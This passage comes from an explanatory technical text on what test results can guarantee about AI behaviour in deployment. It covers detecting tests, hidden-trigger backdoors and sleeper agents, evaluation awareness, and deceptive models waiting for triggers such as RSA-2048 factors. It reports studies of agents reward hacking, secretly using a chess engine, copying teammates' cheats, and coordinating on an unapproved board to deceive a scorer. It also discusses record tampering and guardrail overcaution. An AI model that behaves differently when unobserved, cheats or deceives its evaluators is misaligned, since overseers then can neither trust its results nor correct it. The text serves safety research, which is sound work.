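As an earlier section showed, a policy's failure rate can't rise by more than the total variation distance between D and D′. The same distance determines how well anyone can tell test cases from deployment cases. Consider a detector that labels each case as one or the other. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on cases from D and its accuracy on cases from D′, so guessing gives 50%. For every detector,

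balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + total variation distance)/2

and the best possible detector reaches this limit. A balanced accuracy of 90% therefore implies a distance of at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so the failure rate could rise by as much as 80 percentage points.

A policy could get that much worse if it contained the detector and failed whenever the detector classified a case as deployment. If the detector is right 90% of the time on both test and deployment cases, the policy fails in 10% of test cases and 90% of deployment cases.

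Most developers would notice a failure rate of 10%, but a policy can also respond to a cue that is much rarer in tests than in deployment. Suppose 60% of real requests contain a customer's account number, but only one test in a thousand does. A policy that fails only on requests with an account number, and on all of them, has a failure rate of 0.1% under D and 60% under D′. It has a 37% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests.

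Developers can train their own detector to distinguish test prompts from real ones. If the detector works well, the certificate might not carry over to deployment. Poor performance is less informative, because the policy may be able to use a cue that the detector missed.

An agent can distinguish testing from deployment more easily if it remembers earlier cases. Suppose a cue appears in 50% of test cases and 60% of deployment cases. With one case, an agent using this cue can achieve a balanced accuracy of at most 55%. An agent that remembers 100 cases can count how often the cue appeared and reach about 84%.

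A policy that could recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. The thirty repainted cylinders in an earlier example would be easy to recognise, but a robot that steers by distance alone would drive as before.

### Models with hidden triggers

Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model can have a policy like B. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Later safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. A test sample with only 2023 prompts would have missed the behaviour, however large the sample was. The researchers planted the trigger deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

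Goldwasser and colleagues had proved a stronger result in 2022. Someone who trains a classifier for a client can hide a backdoor that responds to a digital signature embedded in the input, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test based only on inputs and outputs can distinguish this classifier from a normal one. For certain kinds of model, inspecting the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor either. This theorem also concerns deliberate sabotage, but it rules out any general, efficient method of finding hidden triggers by testing alone.

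### Recognising a test and behaving differently

Language models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify alignment tests and often their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grows with model size, following a power law. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated.

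*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In all six models tested, a probe could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. This is the probability that the probe gives a random evaluation prompt a higher score than a random deployment prompt. An AUROC of A implies a total variation distance of at least

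1 − √(2(1 − A))

or about 0.22 when A is 0.7. The two sets of prompts in that study were therefore far enough apart for some policy's failure rate to differ by 22 percentage points between them.

A probe shows only that the information is present in the model. To find out whether it affects behaviour, researchers have to change the cue and measure what the model does. Abdelnabi and Salem did this in 2025 by strengthening or weakening reasoning models' internal representation of being tested. This changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

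A small experiment with GPT-6 Astra shows how much behaviour can depend on wording. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which the model played chess against a strong program, with a prompt that said the test would measure "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. At 95% confidence for each bound, the rate of engine use was at least 86% with the original wording and at most 45% with the definition, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Hoang suggests that the original instruction was ambiguous. Whatever the reason, a certificate for prompts with the definition would have been badly wrong for prompts without it.

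The strongest evidence comes from agents that work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Testing agents alone leaves out this cue. On a new problem with an empty shared record, agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen only an empty record. A test that erases an agent's memory before each problem would miss this effect too.

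In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If those rates held, the overall cheating rate would be about 6% when a tenth of agents had a cheating neighbour and 23% when half did. Deployment risk therefore depends on how cheating spreads, which tests of separate agents don't measure.

Training on cases like those in a test can also make test results differ from behaviour in deployment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not. The improvement would also have appeared on fresh cases of the same kind, because they come from the same distribution D as the test.

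### Counting runs, scenarios and environments

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

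As with the SQL questions and their databases, the right sample size depends on what the score is meant to predict. We can count each run as a case to predict how often Astra would cheat in these 25 scenarios, but we have to count each scenario as one case to predict how often it would cheat in new scenarios. The table applies the held-out kl bound to a score of 0.8%, supposing for illustration that there were 2,500 runs.

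| What the score should predict | Number of cases | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same scenarios | 2,500 runs | 1.3% |
| New scenarios | 25 scenarios | 14% |
| New environments | 11 environments | 27% |

Even the last two limits are optimistic. They treat the scenarios or environments as random draws from a larger population, but the sample includes only scenarios that someone thought of.

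The published confidence interval is also much wider than thousands of independent runs would give. Faisal reports a score of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, whereas 2,500 would give roughly 3.3% to 4.9%.

In any case, runs may not be independent. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Each agent was supposed to be isolated. A discovery shared this way could affect hundreds of runs, so 1,200 agents might provide little more evidence than one. For the same reason, each of Vaid's 256-agent networks is best treated as a single case.

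### The alignment debate over i.i.d. guarantees

AI alignment researchers have argued since 2020 about how much an i.i.d. sample can guarantee. Paul Christiano's proposal *Learning the prior* (2020) prompted one of these arguments. Christiano wanted to avoid relying on a neural network to generalise to new kinds of question. He proposed using machine learning to search for the background assumptions that people find most plausible given the training data. People would use those assumptions to answer a sample of the new questions, and a model trained on their answers would then answer other questions from the same distribution.

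One reply was that training cases that match deployment cases help the model perform well, but a safety guarantee requires only that the cases used for validation come from the same distribution as the deployment cases. This is correct for a held-out bound, which makes no assumption about how the developer trained the policy.

A company can make its test sample match deployment by choosing at random, during deployment, which outputs to check. Suppose it handles a million requests, checks a random 3,000 and finds no failures. The failure rate for that period is then at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence, even if the requests are nothing like the training data. The sample also includes any triggers that were common during the period. But a 0.1% limit still allows about 1,000 failures among the million requests, and it doesn't apply to later requests.

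The main objection concerns deceptive models, which would behave well when they expected people to check or correct them and pursue some other aim when they didn't. Random checks work against such a model only if it can't predict which outputs people will check. Later cases also always differ from earlier ones in some way, such as the date, and a deceptive model could wait for a particular event before pursuing its other aim.

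A standard example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors were not public at the time. A model could behave well until its input included the factors, which it could verify with one multiplication. The developers couldn't create that input for a test because they didn't know the factors. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a similar asymmetry, since a signature is easy to verify but hard to forge.

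Random failures are much easier to detect than failures triggered by a cue. If a model fails once in a million cases whatever the input, enough testing will eventually reveal it, and the 3/n rule gives the number of tests needed. The rule doesn't cover failures triggered by a cue that D can't produce.

Another researcher replied that the developer could remove the difference between D and D′ by training the model on artificial environments drawn from a very broad prior. If the prior gives the real world a positive probability, an assumption called realisability, then every real observation could also have occurred in training, so the model would have no sure way to recognise deployment.

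The density-ratio rule from an earlier section limits R′ only to R/p, where p is the real environment's probability under the prior and R is the average failure rate over all the artificial environments. If p is one in a million, three million environments without a failure would limit R to one in a million, so R′ could still be as high as 100%. Limiting R′ to 10% would require about 30 million environments without a failure. For a world as complex as ours, p would probably be far smaller.

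Critics also doubted that such a model could be competitive, because a useful model would need real text, and real text contains dates, news and other signs that training is over. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether developers can build a prior that assigns the real world a reasonable probability and still produces a capable model. Nobody in the exchange showed how to do so.

### Bounds on harm without an i.i.d. sample

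*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the realisability assumption but drops the i.i.d. assumption. It proposes a guardrail that estimates each action's risk before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

The guardrail uses a list of theories about the world. Each theory assigns probabilities to the whole sequence of future observations, so it can include changes over time. The prior and posterior are distributions over theories rather than policies. Unlike the posterior in a PAC-Bayes bound, this posterior must come from Bayes' rule.

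Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory. If the data come from that theory, the reciprocal of its posterior probability doesn't increase on average as observations arrive. Ville's inequality, which also gave the anytime-valid bounds for logged data, then implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δP*.

This leads to a cautious rule that ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δP*, the true theory stays on the list at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm that any listed theory predicts is then an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

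Suppose there are 100 theories with equal prior probabilities, and δ is 5%. Then δP* is 0.05%, so we could set α to 0.04%. After some observations, four theories remain plausible.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 80% |

The average predicted harm is about 0.09%, so a guardrail based on the average would probably allow the action. The cautious rule keeps the fourth theory and gives a limit of 80%. A simpler bound in the same paper divides the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm by δP*, which here gives a vacuous limit of 160%.

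The rule can protect against a cue that has never appeared. Suppose two theories agree about everything observed so far, but one predicts disaster if the robot moves while the wireless signal is present. Because the data can't separate them, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors. The theory that predicts disaster stays on the list if its prior probability was high enough, and the guardrail then blocks movement when the signal appears. A held-out test without the signal would not have distinguished the two theories.

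However, the same reasoning can keep many false theories on the list. Almost any unfamiliar object could be dangerous under some theory that fits past data. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting overcaution an open problem, and their experiment shows how serious it can be.

In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on ten hidden values, each 0 or 1. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the device exploded and the episode ended. The hidden values allowed 2^10 = 1,024 possible theories with equal prior probabilities, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.005%, and the theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about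 as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions if it permitted a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss an agent that tampers with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts what the records will show. Their predictions match until someone tampers with the records, after which the second theory fits the data better. While the records remain accurate, the cautious list includes both theories if α is small enough. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the first theory.

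The method is still far from practical use with language models. It requires a prior that includes a correct theory of the world, Bayesian calculations over a huge number of theories, and a search for the most pessimistic plausible theory before every action. A neural network could approximate these calculations, but its errors would add a risk that the theorem doesn't cover. The agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

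### Agents that ask for help

A less demanding approach is to have the agent ask a person when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, an agent that does this can avoid catastrophe while asking less and less often, and that its performance eventually approaches that of the person it asks. The proof matters because many learning algorithms with guarantees try every action at least once, which is unacceptable if a mistake is irreversible.

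In practice, the agent has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues tested ways of doing this in 2024 with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin is always next to the right-hand wall, so the training levels don't distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the wall. When the coin is somewhere else, the screen still looks much as it did in training. Sophisticated detectors of unusual inputs worked worse than a simple rule that the agent asks for help after spending a long time on a level. Like the shift alarms for robots, this rule responds to poor progress rather than to unusual images.

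If nobody is available to help, an agent may be able to stop. Bonagiri and colleagues found in 2025 that language-model agents tended to continue despite signs of danger. Telling them that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences, raised their safety score by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. But asking for help and quitting both depend on the agent's cooperation, and a deceptive model that recognised an opportunity to misbehave would have no reason to do either.
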